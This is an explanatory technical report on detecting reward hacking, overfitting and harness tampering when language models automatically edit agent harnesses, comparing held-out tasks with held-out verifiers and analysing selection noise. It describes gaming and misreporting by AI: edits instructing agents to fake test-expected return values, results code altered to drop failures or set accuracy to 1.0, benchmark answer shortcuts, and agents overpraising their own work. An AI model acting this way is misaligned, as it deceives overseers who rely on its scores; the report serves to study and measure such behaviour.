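# Measuring reward hacking in self-improving agent harnesses with held-out verifiers

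## How an agent's harness is improved automatically, and how the loop can be misled

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it run commands, edit files and look things up over many steps without help. The agent's *harness* is everything around the model that shapes how it works on a task: the opening instructions (the prompt), the tools, the memory, written procedures for recurring jobs (skills), and the control code that determines what the model sees next and when it may stop. Until recently, engineers tuned the harness by hand. They read through failed attempts, guessed at the cause, changed something and tried again. In 2026 several research groups gave this job to a language model, inside an automatic loop that edits the harness, scores the result and keeps the versions with the best scores. The scores usually rise, but that doesn't necessarily mean the agent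 has become better at the work, because the loop selects versions using the same score that is used to measure improvement.

### Why a new harness changes the score

The model's weights, the numbers that training produced, stay the same throughout this process. But the model can respond only to the text it is given, and the harness determines that text.

Results on Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of 89 tasks that an agent carries out from a command line, give an idea of how much depends on this. Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, list pass rates for one model, Claude Opus 4.6, in ten different harnesses. They run from 58.0% to 81.8%. (Lee and colleagues could not reproduce the top figure from its published code. The runner-up, at 76.4%, is their own.)

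The main change behind that 76.4% takes about 80 lines of code. Before the model's first turn, the harness runs a single command that lists the working folder, the installed programming languages and package managers, and the available memory, then pastes the output into the prompt. Without this, agents typically spend two to four turns finding the same information. The change helped on 7 of the 89 tasks, and those 7 need unusual software, such as bioinformatics libraries or chess engines.

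Which harness changes help also depends on the model. Engineers at Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not do well enough on long tasks when the harness only condensed the conversation. The harness had to clear the conversation and restart the model with a handoff note.

### One round of the loop

Two roles recur in all of these systems. The *executor* is the model that attempts the tasks inside the harness. The *proposer* is the model that edits the harness. One model can fill both roles, as in *Self-Harness* (2026). The tasks on which the loop tries out its edits form the *search set*, and the check that grades them is the *training verifier*. One round, or *harness update*, goes like this:

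1. The executor attempts the tasks in the search set, and the loop saves a record of each attempt: prompts, tool calls, outputs.
2. The training verifier grades the attempts. For coding tasks it is usually a set of unit tests, short programs that check whether the finished code behaves as it should.
3. The proposer reads the grades and the records and looks for the cause of the failures.
4. The proposer edits the harness.
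5. The executor attempts the tasks again in the edited harness, and the verifier grades the new attempts.
6. The loop keeps the edit or rejects it, depending on the score, and the next round begins.

At the end the loop returns the best version it has tried. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, write the standard selection rule as

$$\hat{H} = \arg\max_{H \in \mathcal{H}_{\text{eval}}} \; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{X}|} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{X}} r(x, \tau_{H,x})$$

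where $\mathcal{H}_{\text{eval}}$ is the collection of harnesses tried, $\mathcal{X}$ is the search set, $\tau_{H,x}$ is the record of the executor's attempt at task $x$ in harness $H$, and $r$ is the grade. The quality of the work enters this formula only through $r$. If $r$ is wrong in some systematic way, the maximum will tend to sit where the error is largest.

So far, the loop has not worked well when the model judges its own attempts without an outside verifier. Anthropic's engineers observed that agents asked to evaluate their own work tend to praise it confidently, even when a person would find it mediocre. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran a loop on a corrected edition of Terminal-Bench without giving it any test results. Averaged over three models, the pass rate went from 68.2% with the starting harness to 67.4% with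 the evolved one. The loop therefore needs a verifier, and any flaws in that verifier carry over to the loop.

Meta-Harness, built by Lee and colleagues, is a simple example of the loop. It stores the code, scores and raw records of every harness tried so far in ordinary folders, and the proposer, a coding agent, searches them as a programmer would. In one run on Terminal-Bench 2, the proposer opened a median of 82 files per round. The run began with a harness that passed 64.4% of the tasks, and the first two edits scored lower, at 58.9% and 57.8%. Both combined a bug fix with new instructions to clean up after the work. The proposer compared the records and concluded that the cleanup instructions had lowered the scores by leading the agent to delete things it still needed. The next four edits also fell short. The seventh added the listing of the machine's contents described above and became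 the best candidate.

*Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, AHE, that gives the proposer a more structured process. The starting harness has only one tool, a command line. The proposer can then edit seven kinds of component, each in its own files: the system prompt, tool descriptions, tool code, middleware (code that runs between the model's steps), skills, settings for helper agents, and long-term memory. Before it does, a separate agent summarizes the records in a report on why each task succeeded or failed. With every edit, the proposer must also write down which tasks it expects to fix and which it may break. The next round compares this forecast with the results and undoes edits that did not work as predicted. Ten rounds took about 32 hours and raised GPT-5.4's score on Terminal-Bench 2 from 69.7% to 77.0%.

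Meta-Harness gives the proposer the full raw history and lets it decide how to use that history, while AHE gives the proposer digested evidence and checks each edit against a prediction. AHE's proposer predicted fixes better than breakages. About a third of the tasks it expected to fix were fixed, roughly five times the rate for random guesses. Only 11.8% of the tasks it expected to break did so, against 5.6% for random guesses, and it failed to foresee most of the damage its edits did. Catching bad edits therefore depends on re-running the tasks, which reveals only the problems the verifier can detect.

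In both systems the proposer has broad access to information, which can help it produce better harnesses. In a text-classification experiment by Lee and colleagues, the median harness reached 34.6% accuracy when the proposer could read only code and scores, and 50.0% when it could also read the raw records. The same access makes cheating possible. The proposer in *Evo-Bench* (2026) can even inspect the expected answers, which the paper acknowledges is necessary for diagnosing failures but creates substantial opportunities for reward hacking. AHE makes the verifier, the run records and the model settings read-only, which stops the proposer from switching off the verifier but not from finding an unintended way to satisfy it.

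### Reward hacking, overfitting and tampering

*Reward hacking* means raising the measured score without accomplishing what the score is meant to measure. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes it as using shortcuts that meet a task's formal requirements but violate its intended objective. This can happen in a harness loop without anyone intending it. *Veritas* (2026) points out that these loops accept the verifier's verdicts without checking them, because they have no other way to tell whether an attempt succeeded, so they end up optimizing for flaws in the verifier.

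*Overfitting* is improvement that depends on peculiarities of the search set or the benchmark and disappears without them. *Harness tampering* is a harness edit that corrupts how results are produced or what happens to them afterwards. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) introduces the term and sorts such edits by the stage they affect, from running the tasks to passing results on to later rounds. In its opening example, a harness change is mostly harmless, but two of its lines replace the measured accuracy with 1.0 just before the program saves it.

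Suppose a loop is improving the harness of an agent that repairs bugs in small software projects. The training verifier runs each project's tests, which the agent can also read, and counts the projects that pass all of them.

It would be reward hacking if the proposer added a line to the prompt telling the agent that, if a test still fails after three tries, it should make the function return whatever value that test expects. Many more projects would then pass with their bugs unfixed.

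An overfitting edit might be a note in the agent's memory that failures involving dates come from the time-zone file. This happens to be true of six projects in the search set, and the agent's repairs there are real. In other projects, the note is useless or sends the agent to the wrong file.

The proposer could tamper with the results by changing the code that reports them so that it leaves out projects on which the agent ran out of time. The pass rate would go up even though the agent's behavior had not changed.

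Each of these edits leads to a different error. When the agent fakes return values, the verifier's verdict on the attempt is wrong. With the time-zone note, every verdict is right, but it is a mistake to expect the same success on other projects. With the missing projects, the individual verdicts may also be right, but the recorded score no longer follows from them. All of these edits remain in the harness after the attempt in which they first helped. Wang, Zhang and Shao stress this point about tampering, because an agent that cheats once spoils one result, whereas later versions of the harness inherit a corrupt edit and build on it.

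The line between overfitting and reward hacking is not always clear. Ding and colleagues count a harness that always gives the same answer as overfitting, because the trick works only on a benchmark whose answer key favors one answer, but one could just as well call it reward hacking. For measurement, the label matters less than what would remove the false gain.

### Changing the tasks and changing the check

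An evaluator can change two things after the loop has finished, the tasks and the check that grades them. *Held-out tasks* are tasks the loop never ran, but the same kind of check often grades them. A *held-out verifier* is a check that is used only to judge the finished harness and whose results never reach the loop. People easily confuse the two because both are called held-out evaluation, but they expose different faults.

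| | Same check as in the loop | New check, hidden from the loop |
|---|---|---|
| **Tasks from the search set** | The loop's own score. Exposes a lucky run if someone repeats it, but neither overfitting nor reward hacking. | Exposes reward hacking that relies on flaws in the training verifier. Misses overfitting to these tasks. |
| **Tasks the loop never ran** | Exposes overfitting to the search set. Misses flaws in the check, and shortcuts that work across the whole benchmark. | Can expose both, but a lost gain does not by itself reveal which of them was at work. |

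The Terminal-Bench 2 results of Meta-Harness and AHE both belong in the top left cell, because each loop searched and reported on the same 89 tasks. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this. They treat the benchmark as a problem to solve rather than a sample to generalize from, and argue that setting tasks aside would have left too few to learn from. They also read the evolved harnesses and searched the code for text copied from particular tasks. This guards against the crudest overfitting, but a general instruction to fake return values contains no task names and would pass the search. High scores in the top left cell can also be misleading. *Harmony Harness* (Yu, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) reports an evolved harness with perfect search-set scores for both working code and secure code, whereas the original harness achieved both together on 46.7% of tasks. The paper presents this as a case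 of reward hacking.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues object that this practice breaks the usual separation of training and test data. Their remedy, which belongs in the bottom left cell, was to divide the 89 tasks into 45 for the search, 10 for choosing among the resulting harnesses and 34 for the final measurement. They used the benchmark's own tests to check the results throughout. *Self-Harness* has the same design, with each benchmark's official verifier grading both the tasks the loop used and the tasks it did not.

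Testing on new projects catches the time-zone note, because their date bugs are elsewhere. It doesn't catch the faked return values. The agent can read the new projects' tests and fake the values they expect, so the gain carries over in full. Changing only the tasks can't expose a grader flaw that the agent can exploit on every task, and the resulting gain even looks like good evidence of general improvement.

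Ding and colleagues found a real shortcut of nearly this kind in LiveMath, a multiple-choice benchmark of research-level mathematics. In 21 of its 35 search-set questions, one option states that another option is correct but that a stronger result can be proven. That option was the right answer all 21 times. Meta-Harness, AHE and a third system each discovered this independently and wrote it into the harness in some form. The same option appears in 53 of the 124 test questions, which the loops never saw. With its evolved harness, one very small executor answered all 53 correctly, but only 22 of the other 71. Its total of 75 is a valid score on unseen questions, but it is little evidence of mathematical ability. The answer key was correct, but the benchmark tested mathematical reasoning only by the letter chosen. A second check that asked for the argument could have exposed the shortcut using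 the same questions.

The top right cell has the opposite weakness. Suppose the evaluator reuses the bug-repair projects from the search set but grades them with hidden tests that use different inputs. The faked return values now fail, but the time-zone note passes because the repairs on those six projects were real. The hidden tests must also differ from the visible ones in the way that matters, which here is their inputs. If they reuse the same inputs, the faked values pass again.

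Changing both the projects and the tests is the most demanding check, but its result is the hardest to interpret. If the gain vanishes on new projects with hidden tests, the cause may be the note or the faked values, and researchers need to change only one of the two to find out which. They usually express the loss as a *gap*, the gain on the training verifier minus the gain on the held-out check, and must confirm that the gap exceeds sampling noise.

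Tampering fits the table less well, because its effect on the score depends on who runs the scoring code. If the final score passes through the results code that the proposer altered, the new score will omit unfinished projects, as the old one did. If the evaluator grades with a clean copy that the proposer could not touch, the false gain disappears in every cell, even on the original tasks with the original tests. The timing of the held-out evaluation also matters, so in *Evo-Bench* it starts only after the selected harness is frozen, and none of its results go back to the proposer. Otherwise, the next round could select for the held-out score too, and the hidden check would become another training verifier.

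## What a score gap can and cannot show

A loop that gains ten points on its training verifier and three on a held-out check has a gap of seven points. Reward hacking could explain the gap, but so could chance, which easily produces gaps of this size on benchmarks with fewer than a hundred tasks.

### The gap in symbols

Call the starting harness $H_0$ and the one the loop returns $\hat{H}$. Let $S_{\text{train}}(H)$ be the average score of harness $H$ on the search set under the training verifier, and $S_{\text{held}}(H)$ its average score under the held-out check, on whichever tasks that check uses. Then

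$$G_{\text{train}} = S_{\text{train}}(\hat{H}) - S_{\text{train}}(H_0), \qquad G_{\text{held}} = S_{\text{held}}(\hat{H}) - S_{\text{held}}(H_0)$$

$$\text{gap} = G_{\text{train}} - G_{\text{held}}$$

*Bad Genius* (Zhu, Huang et al., 2026) defines the same quantity for the case where only the tasks change, and calls it the excess search-set gain. If the verifier changes too, the evaluator can grade the new tasks with both the old verifier and the new one. If $G_{\text{mid}}$ is the gain on the new tasks under the old verifier, the gap is the sum of $(G_{\text{train}} - G_{\text{mid}})$, the loss from changing the tasks, and $(G_{\text{mid}} - G_{\text{held}})$, the loss from changing the verifier.

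At least four things can make the gap positive. The harness may game the training verifier in a way the held-out check rejects. It may overfit the search set. The loop may have picked a version that scored well by luck. Or the held-out tasks may be harder and leave less room for improvement.

Subtracting gains instead of final scores partly solves the last problem. If the held-out tasks lower both harnesses' scores by ten points, those ten points cancel. But suppose half of the held-out tasks are too hard for the executor in any harness, while none of the search tasks are. An improvement that adds ten points on the search set without reward hacking then adds only five on the held-out set, which leaves a gap of five points.

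A gap near zero doesn't show that the harness improved, either. Zhu and colleagues point out that a shortcut in the benchmark's format raises both gains, as the LiveMath shortcut did. A held-out gain can also come from extra computation per task, which Ding and colleagues separate from overfitting and from the remainder.

### How much luck selection adds

Suppose a loop tries twenty harnesses, all equally good, and scores each of them once on 45 tasks. Whatever the harness, the executor passes each task with probability 0.6. The standard error of one harness's score, meaning the typical size of its chance error, is

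$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{45}} \approx 0.073$$

or 7.3 percentage points. The highest of twenty independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. So the winning harness should look about 13.6 points better than it is, with a score near 73.6% instead of 60%. On new tasks it will fall back to 60% on average. If the starting harness has the same true pass rate and an ordinary score, the researchers will see a training gain of 13.6 points, a held-out gain of zero and a gap of 13.6 points. Nobody has cheated, and no edit has done anything at all.

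These numbers are close to those in a real case. Wang and colleagues searched on 45 Terminal-Bench tasks, and the average pass rate on their test tasks was 63.2% both before and after evolution.

The excess grows slowly with the number of harnesses tried and shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks:

| Equally good harnesses tried | 45 tasks | 89 tasks | 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.5 points | 6.0 points | 2.5 points |
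| 20 | 13.6 points | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
| 100 | 18.3 points | 13.0 points | 5.5 points |

The calculation assumes that all tasks are equally hard, that attempts are independent, and that the harnesses' scores are independent of one another. The first assumption is the least realistic. Real benchmarks include tasks that the executor nearly always passes or nearly always fails, and these add little noise. If half the tasks pass with probability 0.9 and half with probability 0.3, the average is still 0.6, but the standard error of a repeated run on the same tasks falls to 5.8 points and the expected excess to 10.8. Luck shared by all the harnesses, such as a slow server on the day of the test, gives none of them an advantage and reduces the excess further.

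Harnesses can also be equally good overall but suited to different tasks, in which case the loop picks the one that suits the search set. Its lead will hold up in repeated runs on that set but disappear on other tasks. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) compares three ways of choosing which versions to keep and notes that accepted edits can overfit under all of them, because each selects on measured scores.

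Usually some candidates are better than others, so part of the winner's lead is real. How much depends on the spread of true quality compared with the noise. If true pass rates have a standard deviation of 3 points and the noise has a standard deviation of 7.3 points, about a seventh of the winner's lead over the average candidate is real. Choosing the winner is still correct, but its score is not a reliable estimate of how good it is.

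### Getting the noise down

The simplest remedy is to run every task several times. In the twenty-harness example, four runs per task reduce the standard error from 7.3 to 3.7 points and the expected excess from 13.6 to 6.8. But extra runs don't make up for too few tasks, because they add no information about tasks outside the sample. Zhu and colleagues therefore average the runs of each task first, then resample whole tasks to compute confidence intervals. Counting three runs of one task as three tasks would make the intervals too narrow.

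Comparing harnesses task by task also makes the measured gap more precise, because differences in task difficulty cancel. When two harnesses with a pass rate of 0.6 are tested on separate sets of 45 tasks, the gap between their scores has a standard error of 10.3 points. The standard error falls to 6.7 points if they attempt the same 45 tasks and get different results on a fifth of them.

How many tasks does it take to detect a true improvement of five points? At the usual 5% significance level, and with an 80% chance of finding the effect, the number is roughly

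$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,v}{0.05^2}$$

where $v$ is the variance of the difference between the two harnesses on a task. With separate tasks for each harness and a pass rate that rises from 60% to 65%, this gives about 1,470 tasks per harness. With shared tasks and one run each, about 620 are enough if results differ on a fifth of them, and about 310 if they differ on a tenth. The 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2, run once with results that differ on a fifth, can reliably detect only improvements of about 13 points or more.

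A gap is noisier than a single gain because it is the difference between two gains. With 45 search tasks and 34 held-out tasks, one run each and results that differ on a fifth of tasks, its standard error is about 10 points. A gap would have to reach about 20 points to be distinguishable from zero, even before allowing for selection. Even a single gain can be quite uncertain in practice. On 21 coding tasks with five runs each, Zhu and colleagues' method improved on the starting harness by 11.43 points, with a 95% interval from 1.90 to 22.86.

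An evaluator who changes only the check can estimate the gap much more precisely by grading the same recorded attempts with both checks, because only attempts on which the checks disagree then add noise. If the checks disagree on 5% of the attempts in each harness, the standard error of the gap on 45 tasks is about 4.6 points.

*Evo-Bench* includes repeated evaluations of unchanged code, which give a measure of run-to-run noise. In one run, a loop driven by Qwen3.6-27B submitted the same code in rounds 8, 10 and 12, and its scores on the 160 validation tasks ranged over 2.2 points. In another run, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's last two rounds evaluated unchanged code and scored 40.4 and 42.6. The range of the three Qwen scores suggests a standard deviation of roughly 1.3 points, although three scores support only a rough estimate. Treating the 160 tasks as coin flips would predict a standard deviation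 of about 4 points. Tasks with near-certain outcomes probably account for much of the difference, and some tasks also give partial credit.

Even this modest noise probably led the Qwen loop to choose the wrong revision. Its best score was 49.7, in round 10, and its final revision scored 45.4. The model attributed most of the drop to chance and kept the final revision without re-running either one. But the lowest score among the three identical revisions was about 47.5, so the final revision was probably worse.

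The 2.2 points reflect only repeated runs on fixed tasks, so they don't account for chance in which tasks the benchmark includes. They also don't show how much the outcome of a second search would differ, because *Evo-Bench* ran every experiment once.

### When a validation set stops being held out

Many loops use a validation set to choose between candidates. *ActiveSaddler* (2026), for example, uses a development set during the search to select candidates and check for regressions and generalization, and keeps a separate test set for the end. A validation set can weed out edits that work only on the search set, but its scores are no longer held out once the loop uses them to choose. If the loop chooses among twenty equally good harnesses after running each once on 45 validation tasks, the winner's validation score is 13.6 points too high, as before, even if the proposer never sees a validation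 task. With only 10 validation tasks, the number that Wang and colleagues set aside, the standard error of a single pass is 15.5 points.

Consulting the set in every round makes matters worse, because later edits depend on earlier results. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on chance errors, shows how much. With 95% probability, none of $k$ harnesses written in advance has a score on $n$ random tasks that is off by more than

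$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/0.05)}{2n}}$$

For twenty harnesses and 45 tasks, that margin is 27 points. It is wide because it holds even when the harnesses resemble one another, a property that *Forging More Tasks into Better Harnesses* (2026) also relies on for its error bound. The simple version of the margin requires that the harnesses exist before anyone sees the results on the validation tasks.

In a loop, each new harness can depend on earlier results. If the proposer is told only whether the loop kept each edit, twenty yes-or-no answers can still lead to about a million different sequences of edits, and the bound must cover every harness in all of them. With 45 tasks, the margin grows from 27 points to 44, and bringing it back to 27 would take about 118 tasks. This is a worst case, since most proposers aren't designed to fit noise. But proposers often receive much more than yes-or-no answers.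 In *Evo-Bench*, the proposer receives task results and full records from the validation set after every evaluation, so this report would call that set a search set.

A test set that researchers open once, after the harness is final, avoids both problems. Zhu and colleagues divided 246 questions about US government financial documents into six separate groups and sealed 76 of the questions until the end, which left the proposer only 49 to learn from. But if researchers see a disappointing test score, change the loop and test again, they are using the test set for selection.

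### What the theory establishes

More tasks and fresh test sets reduce chance errors, but they don't correct systematic errors in the verifier, which are the subject of most reward hacking theory.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) introduced the standard definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. Two measures of success are hackable if switching from one behavior to another can raise the first and lower the second. For a harness loop, that means a positive true training gain and a negative held-out gain. A loop that gains ten points in training and three on the held-out check has a gap but does not meet this definition.

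The 2022 paper also proves that, when the set of possible behaviors is rich enough, the only informative measure that cannot be hacked is one equivalent to the true objective. For finite sets, a measure that is neither equivalent nor hackable always exists, under a condition that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects. The finite case is relevant because a loop tries only finitely many harnesses. However, the theorem gives no way to identify the safe measure without the true objective, and each new harness enlarges the set over which the measure must remain unhackable.

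#### Limited feedback

*Harness Evolution as Learning* (Gan, Gong and Liu, 2026) divides the distance between an evolved harness and an ideal agent into three parts. *Approximation error* is how far the best permitted harness falls short of the ideal agent. *Generalization error* arises because the harness that best fits the available feedback is not the one that works best in future. *Optimization error* arises because the loop fails to find the best-fitting harness. The score gap provides evidence mainly about generalization error, so a loop with no gap can still produce a harness far worse than the best one permitted.

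Their bound on generalization error concerns a harness that stores up to $L$ statements about a user's preferences, learned from $n$ pieces of feedback. Each piece is independently correct with probability $1/2 + \gamma$, and the loop divides the feedback evenly and settles each statement by majority vote. The expected error is then at most

$$L \exp\left(-2\gamma^2 \left\lfloor \frac{n}{L} \right\rfloor\right)$$

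With 200 pieces of feedback that are right three times in four, the upper bound on the error is about 3% for five statements and 82% for ten. For twenty statements, it exceeds 100% and is useless. The actual error may be far smaller than these bounds. A larger memory can cover more preferences, but each statement rests on less evidence.

Gan and colleagues tested memory size with one small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and eight preferences. The rate at which the agent violated the preferences fell from about 77% with no memory to 20% with ten lines of memory, then rose to between 25% and 27% with twenty or more. This pattern fits the theory, but the experiment did not reproduce the theory's mechanism, because the evidence behind each statement did not shrink as the memory grew. The lines came from a pool the model had already learned, and longer memories repeated them. The violation rate may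 have risen only because the model handles long, repetitive lists poorly.

A further theorem shows that a loop can settle permanently at a harness worse than the best-fitting one if updates keep pushing even the best-fitting harnesses away by some minimum amount. The proof assumes this bias and does not show that real loops have it. In the accompanying experiment, two update methods had violation rates near 48% after 24 interactions, compared with 88% without memory and 7% when the prompt stated the preferences. The feedback left out details needed for two of the five preferences, so some of that shortfall was unavoidable.

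The majority vote works in this model because errors in the feedback are independent. If the feedback is consistently wrong about one preference, more feedback only reinforces the mistake.

#### Qualities that no check measures

In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) start from a different limitation, which is that evaluations cover only some of the qualities people care about. They adapt an economic model of employees who neglect duties their employer cannot measure. In their version, an agent divides limited effort among $N$ qualities, each with diminishing returns, and the evaluation covers only $K$ of them. The agent cares partly about the true objective and partly about the score. They prove that the agent puts less effort into the uncovered qualities than is ideal, and that the overall result is worse than the ideal.

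Suppose an agent divides its effort between two equally valuable qualities, passing the tests and handling unusual inputs, and each yields value equal to the square root of the effort spent on it. The ideal split is half and half. If the evaluation covers only the tests and the agent gives equal weight to its score and to total value, it spends 80% of its effort on the tests, and total value is about 5% below the ideal.

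The proof compares the agent with an ideal one, not with the agent before optimization. An evolved harness could fall short of the ideal and still beat the starting harness on every quality, including unmeasured ones. The theorem therefore does not predict that held-out scores will fall, or even that a gap will appear. It also models how one agent divides its effort, not how a loop selects among harnesses.

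Wang and Huang also argue that tools make hacking more severe. If every pair of tools can interact in its own way, ten tools create at least 55 qualities to check and twenty create at least 210, so a testing budget that grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools covers a shrinking share of them. This drop in coverage follows from their assumptions. Their claim that lower coverage makes hacking worse has weaker support, because their first theorem shows only that some distortion exists, not that it grows as coverage falls. Many of the extra qualities might also matter very little. Wang and Huang only conjecture that sufficiently capable agents will start to make their work harder to evaluate.

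#### Errors the verifier cannot see

In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) studied a loop in which a small model answers questions, a stronger model checks the answers, and the rejected ones become training examples with corrected solutions. Let $q$ be the share of answers that are wrong and $\beta$ the share of those wrong answers that the verifier accepts. The missed errors, a share $q\beta$ of all answers, reach the user and produce no corrections to train on. If the initial values are $q_0$ and $\beta_0$, the error rate should therefore level off near $q_0\beta_0$ instead of zero, or lower if learning from the caught errors also fixes some of the missed ones. The derivation assumes that the verifier's blind spot and the mix of questions stay fixed, and that each round corrects a constant share of the caught errors.

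The evidence from real models supports only part of this account. With a 7-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems, the verifier's estimate of the error rate stayed near 3% while the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%. But training made the small model worse, so Rajput and colleagues saw a successful loop level off only in a simulation, where the error rate settled at 25%, below the predicted ceiling of 33%. Their real loop also changed the model's weights and ran with a single random seed.

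A harness loop may increase hidden errors as well as preserve them. The loop above leaves wrong answers that the verifier accepts out of its training data, whereas a harness loop counts them as successes when it chooses between versions. In the closest comparison, a variant of the simulation that also trained on accepted answers, the error rate settled higher, at 30%. Stronger models' mistakes were also harder to catch. With the same verifier, $\beta$ rose from 0.12 for a model with 0.5 billion parameters to 0.55 for one with 14 billion. Rajput and colleagues varied only the model, so it is unknown whether a better harness has a similar effect.

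Their two quantities also give the gap a precise meaning. Assume that both checks grade the same attempts, that the training verifier never rejects correct work, that the held-out check is always right, and that there is no sampling noise. The training score is then $1 - q(1-\beta)$ and the held-out score is $1 - q$. If $\hat{q}$ and $\hat{\beta}$ are the values for the evolved harness, subtracting the gains leaves

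$$\text{gap} = \hat{q}\hat{\beta} - q_0\beta_0$$

The gap is the *change* in the share of attempts that are wrong but accepted. Suppose the starting harness fails on 40% of tasks and the verifier accepts 30% of those failures. Then 12% of all attempts are hidden failures and 28% are visible ones. If the loop fixes every visible failure, the training score rises from 72% to 100% and the true score from 60% to 88%. Both gains are 28 points, so the gap is zero, although 12% of attempts are still wrong. If the loop fixes only 18 points of the visible failures and gets the verifier to accept the other 10 without fixing them, the training score still reaches 100%, but the true score stops at 78% and the gap is 10 points. The gap reveals failures that the loop has newly hidden, while those the verifier missed from the start show up only in the held-out score.

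## Tests on tasks the loop never saw

Several research groups tested evolved harnesses on held-out tasks in 2026. Their results range from no gain on Terminal-Bench to a gain of 16.6 points on a benchmark designed for such tests. Small test sets account for some of the variation, but more of it seems to depend on what the starting harness lacked and whether a single addition could help many tasks.

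### No gain on Terminal-Bench

Wang and colleagues split Terminal-Bench into 45 search tasks and 34 test tasks. They ran AHE on the search tasks and measured the chosen harness on the test tasks, using three models that each acted as both executor and proposer. The loop started from AHE's bare command line and had a budget of five harness versions. They also disabled AHE's fetching of ready-made harnesses for the benchmark from outside, so any gain had to come from the loop's own feedback.

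On the test tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 63.3% to 64.5%, GPT-5.4 stayed at 72.1%, and GPT-5.4 mini fell from 54.4% to 53.0%. The average was 63.2% before and after. Wang and colleagues interpret this as severe overfitting. They think the loop learned shortcuts for particular search tasks instead of better design.

The experiment is too small to settle that. Each figure is an average of two runs of 34 tasks, or 68 attempts, so the changes for Opus and GPT-5.4 mini come to about one attempt each. If two equally good harnesses got different results on a fifth of the tasks in a single run by chance, the difference between their two-run averages would have a standard error of 5.4 points for one model and about 3.1 points for the average of three. The experiment could easily have missed a true gain or loss of five points.

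The average also rose only slightly, from 67.6% to 69.7%, when Wang and colleagues let the loop search all 89 tasks and measured it on the same 89. A drop from that 2.1-point gain to zero on held-out tasks is weak evidence of overfitting. Their best evidence comes from Opus with a doubled budget, which gained 5.1 points when the loop searched and reported on the same tasks but lost 0.3 points on held-out ones. However, these figures come from separate searches, and under the assumptions above, the standard error of the 5.4-point difference is more than 6 points.

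The edits don't look much like overfitting either. The shared harness acquired general rules, such as producing a deliverable early, copying fragile files before changing them, and checking the task's constraints before finishing. Wang and colleagues found many memorized details, including which program version to install for one task, but mainly with a different method that adapts a separate harness to each task.

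The way the loop chose among versions was another weak point. If the true pass rates of five harnesses have a standard deviation of 3 points, the best is on average 3.5 points better than a typical one. Choosing by a single pass over the 10 tasks set aside for selection would gain only about 0.7 of those 3.5 points, because the noise is much larger than the differences between harnesses. The loop may therefore have written a better harness and failed to pick it.

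So the result is better evidence that this loop found little to improve than that it overfitted. Wang and colleagues suggest there may have been little to find because a command line and a basic prompt are enough for most of the solvable Terminal-Bench tasks, and many of the remaining failures may be due to the model.

### Large gains on Evo-Bench

*Evo-Bench* has 160 tasks visible to the proposer and 448 held-out tasks, drawn from five existing benchmarks in three areas: search (finding facts on the web and answering expert-level questions), office work, and general agent tasks. One executor, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, attempts all of them. Nine models each served as proposer for up to 20 rounds, starting with a harness that could only run shell commands and submit an answer.

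All nine improved on it. The table gives held-out scores for four of them and for a combination of harnesses that people had built for the three areas. The overall score counts search and office tasks twice as heavily as general tasks.

| Harness | Search | Office | General | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 11.7 | 38.4 | 48.4 | 29.7 |
| Evolved by GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.5 | 41.6 | 59.4 | 46.3 |
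| Evolved by Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.5 | 39.7 | 56.3 | 45.8 |
| Evolved by GLM-5.2 | 45.4 | 39.2 | 48.4 | 43.5 |
| Evolved by Gemma 4 31B | 24.2 | 40.4 | 50.0 | 35.9 |
| Built by people | 46.7 | 43.9 | 56.3 | 47.5 |
| *Average gain, all nine proposers* | *+25.4* | *+1.2* | *+4.6* | *+11.6* |

Search tasks account for 13.1 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 16.6-point improvement, and for almost nine tenths of the average gain across the nine proposers. The starting harness had no tool for searching the web. GPT-5.6 Sol added one, along with a tool for fetching pages and a filter that strips out scripts and styling. This is a real improvement that naturally carries over to new questions, but it is also an obvious one.

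Each experiment was run only once. This hardly matters for the search result, because even a cautious estimate puts the standard error of a 33-point gain on 256 tasks below 4 points. It matters more for the other results. The general score covers only 64 tasks, so GPT-5.6 Sol's gain of 11.0 points there means seven more tasks solved. Changes in the office score range from a loss of 0.6 points to a gain of 3.3, and chance could explain any of them. All nine gains are measured against the same run of the starting harness, so one unlucky run would inflate them all. The half-point difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 is too small to rank them.

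For three proposers, *Evo-Bench* also gives the final harness's score on the visible tasks. That score was higher than the held-out score by 6.0 points for Qwen3.6-27B, 3.5 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 7.2 for Kimi K2.7 Code. These are differences in final scores, not in gains, so they may only mean that the held-out tasks are harder.

#### How the choice of tasks affects the result

*Evo-Bench* deliberately favors tasks that respond to changes in the harness. To find them, four models first evolved harnesses on 320 unrelated tasks, which yielded 73 versions. A selection procedure reduced these to 12 varied ones, and the executor then attempted 2,329 candidate tasks in each of the 12. The sensitivity of a task $x$ is the correlation

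$$\text{Sens}(x) = \operatorname{corr}\left(m_h(x),\; Q_h^{(-x)}\right)$$

taken across the 12 harnesses, where $m_h(x)$ is the score on task $x$ in harness $h$ and $Q_h^{(-x)}$ is that harness's average on all the other candidates. A task scores high if good harnesses tend to solve it and poor ones don't. The procedure discarded 397 tasks with a sensitivity of zero or less, sorted the rest by difficulty, and took the most sensitive at each level. It then divided them at random into visible and held-out sets.

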